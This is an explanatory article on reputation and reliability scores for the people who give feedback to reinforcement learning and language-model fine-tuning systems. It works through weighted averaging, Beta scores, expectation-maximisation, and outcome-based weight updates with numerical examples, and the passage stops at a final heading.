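# Reputation scores for people who give feedback to reinforcement learning systems

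## How human feedback, outcomes and reputation fit together

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that is high when things have gone well. Over many attempts, the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that the total reward rises. Someone has to define the reward beforehand. This is easy for a video game, where the score can serve as the reward, but hard for a task like scrambling an egg, where a crude substitute tends to produce behaviour that earns the reward but isn't what anyone wanted.

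Human judgements can substitute for a missing reward function. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. The agent kept producing new behaviour while people compared samples of it and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent close to what it achieved with the true reward. With 900 comparisons, in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function.

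Developers now use the same idea to train language models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the method into reward modelling, which turns human preferences into a reward function, and fine-tuning, which makes the preferred answers more likely. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the human preferences.

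Comparisons are only one form of feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, also list demonstrations, evaluations and corrections. The owner of a household robot might show it where the plates go, or comment on where it has just put them. Nor does feedback have to replace the reward: Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, study agents that learn from the environment's reward and from a teacher at the same time. Anyone whose judgements or demonstrations help to train the system is a feedback provider. A critic judges behaviour, and a demonstrator shows it. (In "actor-critic" algorithms the critic is a piece of software, which has nothing to do with the people meant here.)

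### The loop in five steps

A reputation score becomes possible when several providers give feedback repeatedly and it later becomes clear who was right. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) uses the example of a navigation service. A driver asks whether Route A is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m., and a language model offers two answers, one yes and one no.

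1. The providers report. Each of the N providers privately holds a belief b, the probability that "yes" is correct, and states a report p to the system. Nothing forces p to equal b.
2. The system combines the reports into a weighted average. Every provider starts with a weight of 1, so the first round is a plain average.
3. The system trains the policy, with the combined report as the label that says how strongly to prefer one answer over the other.
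4. The system observes the outcome r, which is 1 if the road was congested and 0 if it was clear. In California nearly 40,000 detectors in the road surface supply this information. It reaches outside companies late, so it cannot replace the reports but can be used to judge them.
5. The system updates each provider's score. A provider whose report was close to the outcome keeps most of his weight, and the next of the T rounds begins.

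The distinction between belief and report in step 1 comes from *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017). The paper takes a standard online learning problem, in which an algorithm combines several experts' forecasts each round, and allows the experts to report forecasts that differ from their beliefs.

Schemes differ widely in what they count as an outcome. With a road sensor, the outcome is a matter of fact. An earlier version of the same mechanism, in Hao and Duan's *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), takes the outcome from customers' experience with the deployed model, which is as much a matter of taste as of fact. *Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators* (da Silva, 2009) imagines a married couple, one an aggressive driver and the other timid, teaching a robot to drive their children to school. Both demonstrate,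 and both then criticise the robot's driving. A critique raises its author's reputation if the robot's next drive is better on at least one measure, such as crashes or duration, and worse on none. This measures the effect of the advice on the robot, which is closer to what a trainer cares about, though a drive may improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. Da Silva ran no experiments and wrote that his claim about incentives still needed validation.

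The loop also needs new feedback in every round. If a company collects all its comparisons before training, a provider's score can still help clean the data, but there is no later round in which the provider could gain or lose influence.

### One round in numbers

Suppose three critics answer the traffic question and the road turns out to be congested, so r = 1. Anna is accurate and reports 0.9. Ben knows nothing and this time guesses 0.2. Carl has a weak hunch that the road is congested. His honest report would be 0.6, but he exaggerates and reports 1.

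The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a report was from the outcome. A common choice is the squared difference, (p − r)². It gives Ben a loss of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, Anna 0.01 and Carl 0.

The system stores each person's reputation score as a weight w. The step size α sets how much one outcome can change that weight. Under the usual rule, the system multiplies the old weight by 1 − α × loss. With α = 0.4, Ben's mistake lowers his weight from 1 to 0.744, whereas α = 0.1 would have lowered it to 0.936.

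A provider's weight means little on its own. The share π is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Each critic began with a share of one third.

| | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report p | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Loss when r = 1 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Weight after the round (α = 0.4) | 0.996 | 0.744 | 1 |
| Share after the round | 0.364 | 0.272 | 0.365 |

In the loop above, a provider's share is the weight of their report in the average. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) describes systems that instead pick one provider at random and follow their advice. In those systems, a provider's share is their chance of being picked.

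Carl, the exaggerator, finishes this round slightly ahead of Anna by luck. A single outcome is weak evidence about a provider, so a score has to accumulate over many rounds before it is informative.

### What is wrong with a plain average

Suppose the three critics continue for ten rounds. Anna always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the answer that proves correct. Ben tosses a coin to choose between assigning 0.2 and 0.8, and he favours the correct answer in five rounds. Carl always assigns a probability of 1 to the answer his hunch favours, and he is right in six rounds. Ben and Carl are both right in three rounds, both wrong in two, and only one of them is right in the other five.

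Anna's losses add up to 0.1, Ben's to 3.4 and Carl's to 4.0. A system that gives all three an equal say has a total loss of 1.48. That is far better than following Ben or Carl, because their mistakes partly cancel, and far worse than following Anna. The difference between the system's total loss and that of the provider who turns out best in hindsight is the regret, here 1.48 − 0.1 = 1.38. (Where providers may misreport, Roughgarden and Schrijvers measure the best provider by what he believed rather than by what he said. Anna is honest, so it makes no difference to her.)

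The system never updates each person's share, so if the same pattern repeats, the regret reaches 13.8 after a hundred rounds and 138 after a thousand. Most of the loss comes from giving Anna only a one-third share. Carl's dishonesty matters less, since the ten-round loss would still have been 1.41 if he had reported his true 0.6 every time. With the update rule above and α = 0.4, the shares after ten rounds are about 74% for Anna, 16% for Ben and 10% for Carl. Over ten more rounds with those shares, the system's loss would be 0.43 instead of 1.48.

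Hao and Duan proved this in their 2024 paper. They suppose that one critic is always exactly right and the others are so wrong that the squared error of the plain average is at least one half in every round. Over T rounds, the best critic's total loss is zero and the system's is at least T/2, so the regret grows in proportion to T. (The one-half figure requires at least four critics, because with three, one of them perfect, the error cannot exceed 4/9. Any constant above zero would work.) This worst case proves only that a plain average can fail in this way. When critics have similar skill and make unrelated mistakes, a plain average may well beat every one of them, making the regret negative.

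Experiments with simulated teachers are consistent with the proof. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), the learner accepted all advice, right or wrong, and even a small proportion of bad advice considerably harmed its learning.

### Two jobs for one score

A reputation score can be used to estimate who is reliable and to give people an incentive to be honest. These two uses are easy to confuse because the same score is often used for both.

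Economists have drawn this distinction in online markets. *Reputation feedback and trust in online platforms* separates two reasons why a buyer may be unsure of what he will get. The seller may be hiding an existing defect, such as a fault in a flat to let, or the quality may depend on what the seller does when nobody is looking. Past ratings reveal something about the defect, while the prospect of future ratings gives the seller a reason to behave. Jurca (2007), in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems*, treats the two mechanisms separately, as "signaling" and "sanctioning", and opens with a letter from an eleventh-century merchant in Palermo that contains both. The merchant regrets ignoring the information people had given him about the reliability of his partner in Alexandria. He also describes an incentive when he explains that he sold the partner's pepper in a bad market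 because he feared suspicion might fall on him.

The older concern with feedback providers is the statistical one of estimating their reliability. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) estimated the reliability of eight simulated trainers while an agent learned a small version of Pac-Man. The agent did better than one that assumed the same fixed reliability for every trainer. The simulated trainers had no stake in the estimates and could not react to them.

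When providers react to how they are scored, even a score that looks sensible can encourage them to misreport. Hao and Duan give an example in their 2026 paper. A platform gives a weight of 1 to anyone whose report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to anyone between 0.2 and 0.5 away, and 0 to everyone else. Suppose a provider believes the probability that the outcome will be 1 is 0.6. If he reports 0.6, he gets a weight of 0.5 when the outcome is 1 and 0 when it is 0, for an expected weight of 0.3. If he reports 0.8 or more, he gets a weight of 1 when the outcome is 1 and 0 otherwise, for an expected weight of 0.6. He can therefore double his expected weight by exaggerating, even though the rule gives more weight to reports closer to the outcome. Scoring reports with a proper loss fixes this, because the expected loss is lowest when the report equals the provider's belief. The squared difference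 between the report and the outcome is a proper loss.

Hao and Duan also prove that a common family of reliability estimates fails against strategic workers. These estimates infer the truth from the workers' reports, so a worker can look reliable by siding with the majority. Conversely, a worker can be honest and still be of no use, as Ben would be if a perfect incentive made him admit that he has no idea.

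### Three reasons for a bad report

A provider can give a wrong report by mistake, to get a high score, or to get the system to learn something in particular. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about another.

People also make honest mistakes, which have no motive behind them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, even when one clip is plainly better. No incentive will remove such mistakes, so the system can only estimate how often they happen and discount the feedback accordingly.

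Most of the theory assumes that people want a high score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers point to opinion pollsters, whose public ratings on the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight can affect their future revenue. The evidence that people distort their reports to raise their scores is weaker than the papers suggest. Hao and Duan, like Roughgarden and Schrijvers, cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may announce a 25% chance of rain when they believe it is 5%. Hao and Duan attribute this to a wish for influence over a combined forecast. Roughgarden and Schrijvers attribute it to people's dislike of being surprised by rain, which has little to do with a score. Hao and Duan's other example is workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who claim experience or devices they do not have to get better-paid work. These workers give false answers to screening questions,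 which is different from distorting their judgements about a model's output.

A provider who wants to steer the system cares about the combined report and what the policy learns from it. Suppose Anna and Ben both report 0.5, and Carl believes 0.7 and wants the average to be 0.7 too. With equal weights, an honest report from Carl brings the average to 0.57 and a report of 1 brings it to 0.67, so he exaggerates. If he cared only about his weight, he would report 0.7, because reporting 1 raises his expected squared loss from 0.21 to 0.30. Each member of the couple with the driving robot may likewise be tempted to praise whatever resembles their own driving.

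Hao and Duan's 2024 paper opens with the example of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards his own opinion. The labeler in their model, however, tries only to maximise the sum of his weights over all rounds, and doesn't consider what the language model learns. Their proof that honesty is his best strategy therefore applies to someone who wants a high score, but not necessarily to someone who wants to influence what the model learns.

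## Estimating who is reliable when providers are honest but make mistakes

Statistical methods estimate how often a provider makes honest mistakes. For critics, the weight w in this section is the estimated probability that a provider's feedback is right. The methods differ mainly in how they decide which feedback was right.

### Counting good and bad feedback

The simplest estimate is a tally. A critic with 8 good answers and 2 bad ones has a success rate of 80%, but ten answers are not much evidence, and a newcomer with one good answer would have a rate of 100%. The Beta reputation score adds one imaginary good answer and one imaginary bad one to everybody's tally:

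w = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The name comes from the Beta distribution. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, this distribution describes how plausible each rate is given the tally. The score w is its mean. A newcomer starts at 0.5. The critic with 8 good and 2 bad answers has a score of 9/12 = 0.75. Another bad answer would lower his score to 9/13 = 0.69, while a good one would raise it to 10/13 = 0.77.

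After n answers, the next one moves the score 1/(n + 3) of the way to 1 if it is good, or to 0 if it is bad. A critic with 80 good and 20 bad answers therefore drops only from 0.794 to 0.786 after another mistake. Such small changes make sense if reliability never changes, but a critic who becomes careless after a thousand good answers will keep a high score for a long time.

A tally also doesn't show whether a critic is careless or overworked. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, points out that trust researchers usually assume a provider can handle any number of requests without doing worse work. A system that sends most of its questions to the people with the best scores may overload them and make their feedback worse.

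### Checking trainers against the agent's own experience

Counting a trainer's good and bad answers requires a way to tell them apart, and Yamagata and colleagues use the game's reward for this. While their Pac-Man agent plays, trainers comment "right" or "wrong" on individual moves. The agent gradually learns to estimate which move is best in each situation, and a trainer who keeps contradicting a well-founded estimate is probably unreliable. An earlier algorithm, Advise, could turn such comments into a policy, but it handled only one trainer and had to be given that trainer's reliability in advance. The new method estimates reliability in two steps and uses the estimate in a third.

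1. The system estimates how often a trainer is right about one move in one situation. Suppose he has praised the move three times and criticised it once, and the agent's experience gives the move a probability P = 0.8 of being the best. Praise is right if the move is best and criticism is right if it isn't, so w = (P × praise + (1 − P) × criticism) / (praise + criticism) = (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) / 4 = 0.65. The comments of someone who is right 65% of the time are evidence about the move, and they raise P to 0.93, which in turn raises w to 0.72. The system repeats the two calculations until the numbers settle, here at w = 0.73.

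2. The system averages these local estimates into one weight per trainer. It moves the old weight a fraction α of the way towards each new estimate, where α = new precision / (new precision + accumulated precision). The precision of an estimate grows with the number of comments in that situation and with the size of the values the agent has learned there. If all estimates were equally precise, α would be 1, then 1/2, then about 1/3, much as in an ordinary average. The system also shrinks the accumulated precision by 2% at every step. This keeps α from falling below about 0.02, so the weight can still follow a trainer whose reliability changes.

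3. The system combines the trainers by multiplication. For each move it computes wᴰ × (1 − w)ᴱ for every trainer, where D is his praise minus his criticism of that move and E is the same difference summed over all other moves. It multiplies the N results together, and then by the probability that the agent's own policy gives the move.

Under this rule, one word of praise from a trainer with w = 0.8 makes a move four times as likely relative to the alternatives. Praise from a trainer with w = 0.5 has no effect, and praise from one with w = 0.2 makes the move a quarter as likely. Someone who is wrong 80% of the time is therefore as useful as someone who is right 80% of the time, whereas in a weighted average with positive weights, the best option is to give the first person's feedback almost no weight.

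The precision in step 2 matters most early in training. An untrained agent with four possible moves gives each a 25% chance of being best, so step 1 scores a trainer's first praise at w = 0.25, worse than a coin toss. But the agent's learned values start at zero, so this estimate has almost no precision and hardly affects the average.

To simulate the eight trainers, Yamagata and colleagues took a program that had mastered the game on a five-by-five grid and corrupted its answers at fixed rates. The trainers' reliabilities ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and each gave feedback about a fifth of the time. Averaged over 200 runs of 2,000 games, the estimated weights converged to the true ones, and the agent learned faster than from the game's reward alone. In separate runs with a single trainer, reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 helped about equally. Fixing the weight at 0.8 severely harmed learning when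 the trainer's true reliability was different.

The test favored the method because the simulated trainers erred exactly as the model assumes, at random and at the same rate in every situation. A real trainer might be good at collecting pellets but bad at avoiding ghosts, and the method would give him one average weight for both. Yamagata and colleagues leave separate weights for different groups of situations to future work.

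### Letting the panel mark its own answers

Checking trainers against experience requires an environment that rewards the agent often enough to learn from. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) describes a multi-trainer system for tasks in which reward is rare. The trainers say whether the agent's action was the best available, and the system uses their combined answer both to reward the agent and to judge which trainers were right.

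Each trainer's weight is in effect the Beta score above, if the system starts with an even chance that the trainer is right. Guo and colleagues write it as belief plus half the uncertainty, where belief = good / (good + bad + 2) and uncertainty = 2 / (good + bad + 2). For 8 good and 2 bad answers, this is 0.667 + 0.083 = 0.75, as before. The system also uses the uncertainty separately to decide how to combine the answers.

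Suppose Anna has 10 good answers and no bad ones, Ben has 5 and 5, and Carl has 6 and 4. Their weights are 0.92, 0.50 and 0.58. Anna calls an action good, while Ben and Carl call it bad. In a weighted vote Anna loses, because she has only 0.46 of the total weight. Bayes' rule gives the opposite result. If the action is good, Anna is right and the other two are wrong, so the probability of these answers is 0.92 × 0.50 × 0.42. If the action is bad, the probability is 0.08 × 0.50 × 0.58. The first product is almost eight times the second, so the action is good with a probability of 0.89.

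MTIRL mixes the two results, and the vote's share of the mixture equals the trainers' average uncertainty. Here that share is 1/6, and the mixture is 0.82 in favour of "good". The vote's share is largest at the start, when the weights are little more than guesses and multiplying them could magnify an early mistake.

The system then adds its confidence to the tallies, instead of a whole point. Its confidence is the gap between the two probabilities, 0.82 − 0.18, or about 0.63 using the unrounded probabilities. Anna's good count rises by 0.63, and so do Ben's and Carl's bad counts. Ben's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.48 and Carl's from 0.58 to 0.55. The system also stores the answers. When the agent meets the same situation and action again, the system recalculates the verdict with the latest weights and asks the trainers again with a probability of 1 minus its confidence.

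Guo and colleagues tested the voting rule on 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 50 simulated trainers, each of whom had a 10% chance of answering any given question. They varied the trainers' average accuracy from 51% to 100% and repeated each setting 100 times. The mixture was nearly always the most accurate method, but plain voting did slightly better when all trainers had the same accuracy, below 75%, since there were no differences between them to discover. Only 487 of 900 statistical comparisons were significant, so the mixture's advantage is less clear than its accuracy ranking suggests.

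In a second test, five simulated trainers gave feedback to an agent that had to cross a ten-by-ten grid without falling off a cliff. When the trainers' average accuracy was 70%, the agent came about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with around 70% for an agent with a single trainer. Asking the trainers after every action took around ten times as many queries and didn't produce better policies.

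In both tests, an answer was "bad" if it disagreed with the panel's verdict, whether or not the verdict was correct. Guo and colleagues therefore have to assume that more than half of the trainers exceed a basic level of accuracy.

### Inferring the truth and the reliabilities together

MTIRL settles most questions as they arrive. A method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 instead goes over all the answers repeatedly. It starts with a guess about everyone's reliability, then alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current reliabilities to calculate how probable each possible answer is to every question. The maximisation step sets each person's reliability to the average probability that their answers were right. Yamagata and colleagues use the same procedure, called expectation-maximisation (EM), but add the game's reward as evidence, whereas Dawid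 and Skene use only the answers.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each answer ten yes-or-no questions. They all agree on four. Ben disagrees with the other two on three questions, and Carl does on another three. EM starts with the assumption that everyone is right 70% of the time and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a unanimous answer then has a 0.93 probability of being correct, and a two-to-one majority has a 0.70 probability. Anna was always in the majority, so her new reliability is (4 × 0.93 + 6 × 0.70) / 10 = 0.79. Ben and Carl were each in the minority three times, so their new reliability is 0.67.

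| | Start | After one pass | After two passes | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Carl | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

EM eventually rates Anna as infallible, although nobody has checked any of the answers. This is reasonable if people are usually right and make their mistakes independently, because the person who agrees most with the others probably knows the most. But the ten answers would be the same if Anna knew nothing and had guessed what the others would say.

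The full model replaces the single reliability with a table of error rates for each person. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use it in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* for critics who compare two responses and may prefer either one or call a tie. Each critic's table holds nine probabilities, one for each combination of true and stated preference, so it can describe someone who calls a tie whenever they are unsure. Each critic's weight is the average of the three entries where the true and stated preferences match. Each pass of EM either raises the probability of the observed answers under the model or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

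### Why copying the majority pays

Hao and Duan use a two-round counterexample to show that EM gives critics a reason to be dishonest. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each start with a weight of 0.7, based on 7 good marks and 3 bad ones. Ben and Carl both answer "yes". Anna believes the probability b that "yes" is correct is only 0.2.

If Anna also says "yes", EM calculates a probability of 0.93 that "yes" is correct. She gets 0.93 of a good mark, and her weight rises to 7.93/11 = 0.721. If she says "no", EM still gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, so she gets only 0.30 of a good mark and her weight falls to 7.30/11 = 0.664. Copying is better for her whatever the true answer is, because EM doesn't use the true answer in its calculation.

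In Hao and Duan's proof, an honest critic with belief b answers "yes" with probability b. The expected gain from always copying is then (1 − b) × (y + n − 1) / (marks + 1). The values y and n are EM's probabilities that the majority is correct after Anna says "yes" and "no", respectively, and "marks" is the number of marks she starts with. In the example, the gain is 0.8 × 0.63 / 11 = 0.046. The gain is positive for every belief below 1, as long as EM starts by assuming that people are right more often than not.

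The proof covers the case where everyone else answers "yes", so it shows only that honesty is not always best. In practice Anna would have to guess what the others will say, and she gains nothing by lying when she expects them to agree with her. She has the most reason to lie when she knows something that they do not, which is also when her honest answer would be most valuable. Peer prediction methods, a separate family, are designed to reward honesty without an observed outcome. Updating weights from outcomes avoids the problem, because agreeing with a mistaken majority then reduces the weight given to a person's answers.

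Their second construction works even if no one is trying to raise their score. Anna is always right, while Ben and Carl always give the same wrong answer. EM starts with a reliability estimate of 0.7 for everyone. Anna's estimate falls to 0.3 after one pass and 0.07 after two, then approaches zero. The system adopts the wrong answer and loses 1 in every round, while Anna loses nothing, so its regret over T rounds is T, the largest possible. An honest shared misconception would have the same effect as the adversarial majority Hao and Duan describe, because EM uses only the reports. Yamagata's method is better protected because it checks each trainer's feedback separately against the game's reward.

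### Estimating the expertise of demonstrators

Demonstrators are harder to compare than critics. Two people who show a robot how to clean a kitchen may never face the same situation, and several actions may be equally good. In standard imitation learning, the system copies all demonstrations as if they came from equally skilled people, so it also learns the mistakes of the less skilled ones.

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents ILEED, a method that estimates the best policy and each demonstrator's expertise at the same time. ILEED requires a record of who gave each demonstration, but no rewards or prior information about the demonstrators' skill.

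The method gives each demonstrator a list of numbers for his skills and each situation a list of numbers for the skills it requires. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds the results to get a match m, and converts m to an expertise w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), which always lies between 0 and 1. For example, if washing dishes requires only the first skill and vacuuming only the second, a demonstrator with skills of 2 and −1 has an expertise of 0.88 at washing dishes and 0.27 at vacuuming. The system can therefore learn dishwashing from one person and vacuuming from another, unlike with Yamagata's single weight per trainer.

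Expertise determines how closely a demonstrator follows the best policy. ILEED assumes that a demonstrator with expertise w chooses each action with probability w × (the best policy's probability) + (1 − w) / (number of actions). If there are four actions and the best policy always takes the same one, someone with an expertise of 0.6 takes that action 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. For continuous movements, such as a robot arm's, lower expertise means a wider spread around the best movement. ILEED adjusts the policy, the demonstrators' skills and the situations' requirements together to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. If everyone's expertise were set to 1, the method would reduce to standard imitation learning.

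Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds and on human data for robot control and chess endgames. ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, improving the final reward by 7% on average and by up to 60%. The learned policy could outperform the best demonstrator, which is possible when different people are good at different parts of a task.

Demonstrations alone do not always show who is skilled. Beliaev and colleagues note that a hesitant policy followed perfectly can produce the same actions as a decisive policy followed badly. They prove that the system can find the best policy if it already knows which skills each situation requires and those requirements overlap suitably between situations. The model also treats mistakes as random, so if most drivers cut the same corner, ILEED could treat this as the best policy and mark down the careful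 driver who doesn't, just as EM marked down Anna.

### Reliability in preference data for language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried to adapt these ideas to the comparisons that train language models. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that existing ways of estimating annotation quality are difficult to apply to preference data. Huang and colleagues still use the Dawid-Skene model, however. They use EM to choose the preferred response in each pair and drop the pairs it labels as ties. They then give more weight in training to pairs where reliable critics agree, whereas standard training treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. In their main setting, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.50, so disagreement reduces a pair's influence by less than half.

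Huang and colleagues used two datasets of real human judgements, one with 10,461 comparisons from 227 people and the other with 11,824 comparisons. In the first, the average weight was 0.65, but some people scored below 0.4, mostly because they had judged very few pairs. Unlike plain EM, the Beta score protects newcomers against this by including imaginary answers. The second dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so they used each judgement's position in the list, from first to sixth, as a substitute. That may help to clean the data, but it can't give anyone a reputation, because one position may combine judgements from several people.

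Huang and colleagues trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with three training methods, with and without the reliability estimates, and compared the models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models. Using the estimates raised scores in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them significantly. For one model trained with direct preference optimisation, the win rate on difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. It was 42.5% without the EM step and 45.4% without the extra emphasis on agreement, so the EM step mattered more. Simply discarding the comparisons that annotators felt least confident about raised the rate to 45.2%, about half of the total gain. This filter helped much less on the other benchmark.

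Another approach builds reliability into the reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is common to give each annotator a parameter β for how closely their choices follow the underlying reward. In the usual formula, an annotator chooses the better response with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵝᵈ), where d is the difference in reward between the two responses. An annotator with β = 0.5 is right 62% of the time when d = 1 and 82% of the time when d = 3. This is more realistic than a fixed error rate, since people make fewer mistakes when one response is obviously better.

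All of these models assume a right answer from which people deviate. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and need not be the only correct answer. A low weight may therefore mean that someone has unusual taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether there is always a preference to measure. Some annotators have a stable preference, some have a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, and some answer without having one. According to the paper, researchers do not yet have tools to tell which case a given answer reflects.

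## Updating a provider's weight from the outcome of his feedback

If the system eventually learns which response was better, it can compare each critic's report with that outcome and reduce his weight in proportion to his error. It then doesn't have to infer the better response from the critics' agreement. In 2024, Hao and Duan proposed this method for fine-tuning language models, and their 2026 extension uses the same update rule.

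### One round of the mechanism

The mechanism follows the loop from the first section, but each round covers a batch of m prompts.

1. The language model writes two responses to every prompt. It does this in the state in which the previous round left it. In the first round it has had only ordinary supervised training, and the system keeps a copy of that first version as a reference for step 4.
2. Each critic reports a probability p that the first response is better.
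3. The system combines the reports on each prompt into the weighted average q = Σ(w × p) / Σw, where both sums run over the N critics.
4. The system trains the language model on the combined reports by direct preference optimisation.
5. The system observes the outcome r for each prompt, which is 1 if the first response proved better and 0 if the second did.
6. The system calculates each critic's mean squared error, L = Σ(p − r)² / m, where the sum runs over the m prompts. It then updates his weight with the step size α:

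new w = w × (1 − α × L)

According to Hao and Duan, current practice consists of the first four steps with equal weights. The last two steps add almost no overhead. With 50 critics and 20 prompts, each critic sends 80 bytes per round, and the platform needs about 4,000 arithmetic operations to combine the reports and update the weights. Fine-tuning the model takes far more computation.

The update rule predates its use for language models. Roughgarden and Schrijvers call multiplying an expert's weight by 1 − α × loss the standard update. They showed in 2017 that if the loss is the squared error, an expert who cares about his weight has no reason to misreport. (The formula in their corollary squares the whole factor by mistake, but the proof uses the correct formula.) Their system uses the weights to predict one of two outcomes. Hao and Duan instead use the weighted average as a training label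 and update the weights once per batch of prompts.

Updating once per batch makes the weights steadier but slower to change. Suppose a critic reports 0.9 on two prompts and is right about only one of them. His losses are 0.01 and 0.81, which average to L = 0.41, so with α = 0.1 the system multiplies his weight by 0.959. Two separate updates would have multiplied it by 0.999 × 0.919 = 0.918. Averaging over a batch of 50 prompts largely cancels out good and bad luck, but the whole batch can't lower a weight more than a single prompt could.

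The mechanism also needs critics to give probabilities, which most preference datasets don't contain. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, for example, said which clip was better without giving a probability. If critics can only choose, p is always 0 or 1 and L is the fraction of wrong choices. The update still works as a count of mistakes, but a critic can't report a belief of 0.6.

### How the combined report changes the language model

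Direct preference optimisation compares the model in training with the reference. For a pair of responses y and y′, it calculates

g = k × [ln(new(y) / ref(y)) − ln(new(y′) / ref(y′))]

where new(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, and ref(y) is the probability that the reference gives to it. The constant k controls how closely the model stays to the reference. If training has made y more likely relative to y′, g is positive. The function σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) turns g into a probability that y is the better response, and training minimises the average of −ln σ(g).

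This formula, as Hao and Duan print it, assumes that y definitely won, so it cannot handle a combined report such as q = 0.57. The natural solution is to count the pair as a win for y with probability q and for y′ with probability 1 − q. The loss then becomes −q × ln σ(g) − (1 − q) × ln σ(−g), which is lowest when σ(g) = q.

With k = 1, a model that fits this label perfectly multiplies the odds of y against y′ by q / (1 − q). A combined report of 0.567 raises the odds by a factor of 1.3, and one of 0.845 raises them by a factor of 5.5. More accurate weights can therefore change how far the model moves even when they don't change which response wins. If the system used q only to pick a winner, these two reports would train the model in the same way.

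### Three critics over a hundred rounds

This example reuses the traffic question from the first section, with one prompt per round and α = 0.1. The road is congested, so r = 1. Anna reports 0.9 and Ben 0.2, as before, but Carl now reports his honest 0.6 instead of exaggerating. The second half of the table shows the results if the same losses recur for 100 rounds.

| | Anna | Carl | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
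| Report p | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Squared error L | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Weight after 1 round | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.936 |
| Share after 1 round | 0.342 | 0.337 | 0.321 |
| Weight after 100 rounds | 0.905 | 0.199 | 0.001 |
| Share after 100 rounds | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.001 |

One round hardly moves the shares of influence from their starting value of one third. After 100 rounds, Anna's share is 82%, and the combined report has risen from 0.567 to 0.845. With weekly rounds, as in Hao and Duan's example, 100 rounds take almost two years.

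Assuming constant losses makes Anna look better than she would in practice. To lose 0.01 in every round, she would always have to be right while claiming to be only 90% sure. Suppose instead that she is right in nine rounds out of ten and Carl in six out of ten, while Ben tosses a coin to choose between 0.2 and 0.8. The average losses are then 0.09 for Anna, 0.24 for Carl and 0.34 for Ben. After 100 rounds, Anna's share is 0.77, Carl's is 0.17 and Ben's is 0.06.

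### Why only the ratios matter

All three weights fall, including that of the best critic. No outcome can raise a weight, because L is never negative, and only a perfect set of reports leaves it unchanged. This doesn't harm the combined report, because halving everyone's weight would leave every share unchanged. Hao and Duan note that, for the same reason, the weights could start at 1/N instead of 1.

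The shares depend on the ratios between the providers' weights. In the example, each round multiplies the ratio of Anna's weight to Carl's by 0.999 / 0.984, or about 1.015, so that ratio doubles every 46 rounds. The ratio of her weight to Ben's doubles every 11 rounds.

A critic who improves must become more accurate than the others to win back his share. After 100 rounds, Anna has 674 times Ben's weight. If Ben then became as accurate as she is, the ratio would stay at 674. If he became perfect while she went on losing 0.01 per round, he would need about 6,500 more rounds to catch up.

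A newcomer can instead have the advantage. Someone who joins after those 100 rounds with a weight of 1 gets a share of 0.47, more than Anna's 0.43, before he has answered a question. Ben could get the same share by opening a new account. In their analysis of late arrivals, Hao and Duan assume that the newcomer starts with less weight than the established worker he competes with. A platform would have to ensure this by setting the starting weight relative to the current weights.

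The system uses only the shares, but the critic in Hao and Duan's model cares about his own weight, which depends only on his own reports and the outcomes. Critics therefore don't have the reason to copy the majority that they have under expectation-maximisation (EM). Suppose α = 0.1 and Anna gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, but her two colleagues have said "yes". She expects to keep 98.4% of her weight if she reports 0.2, and only 92% if she reports 1.

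### Why the average and the median never catch up

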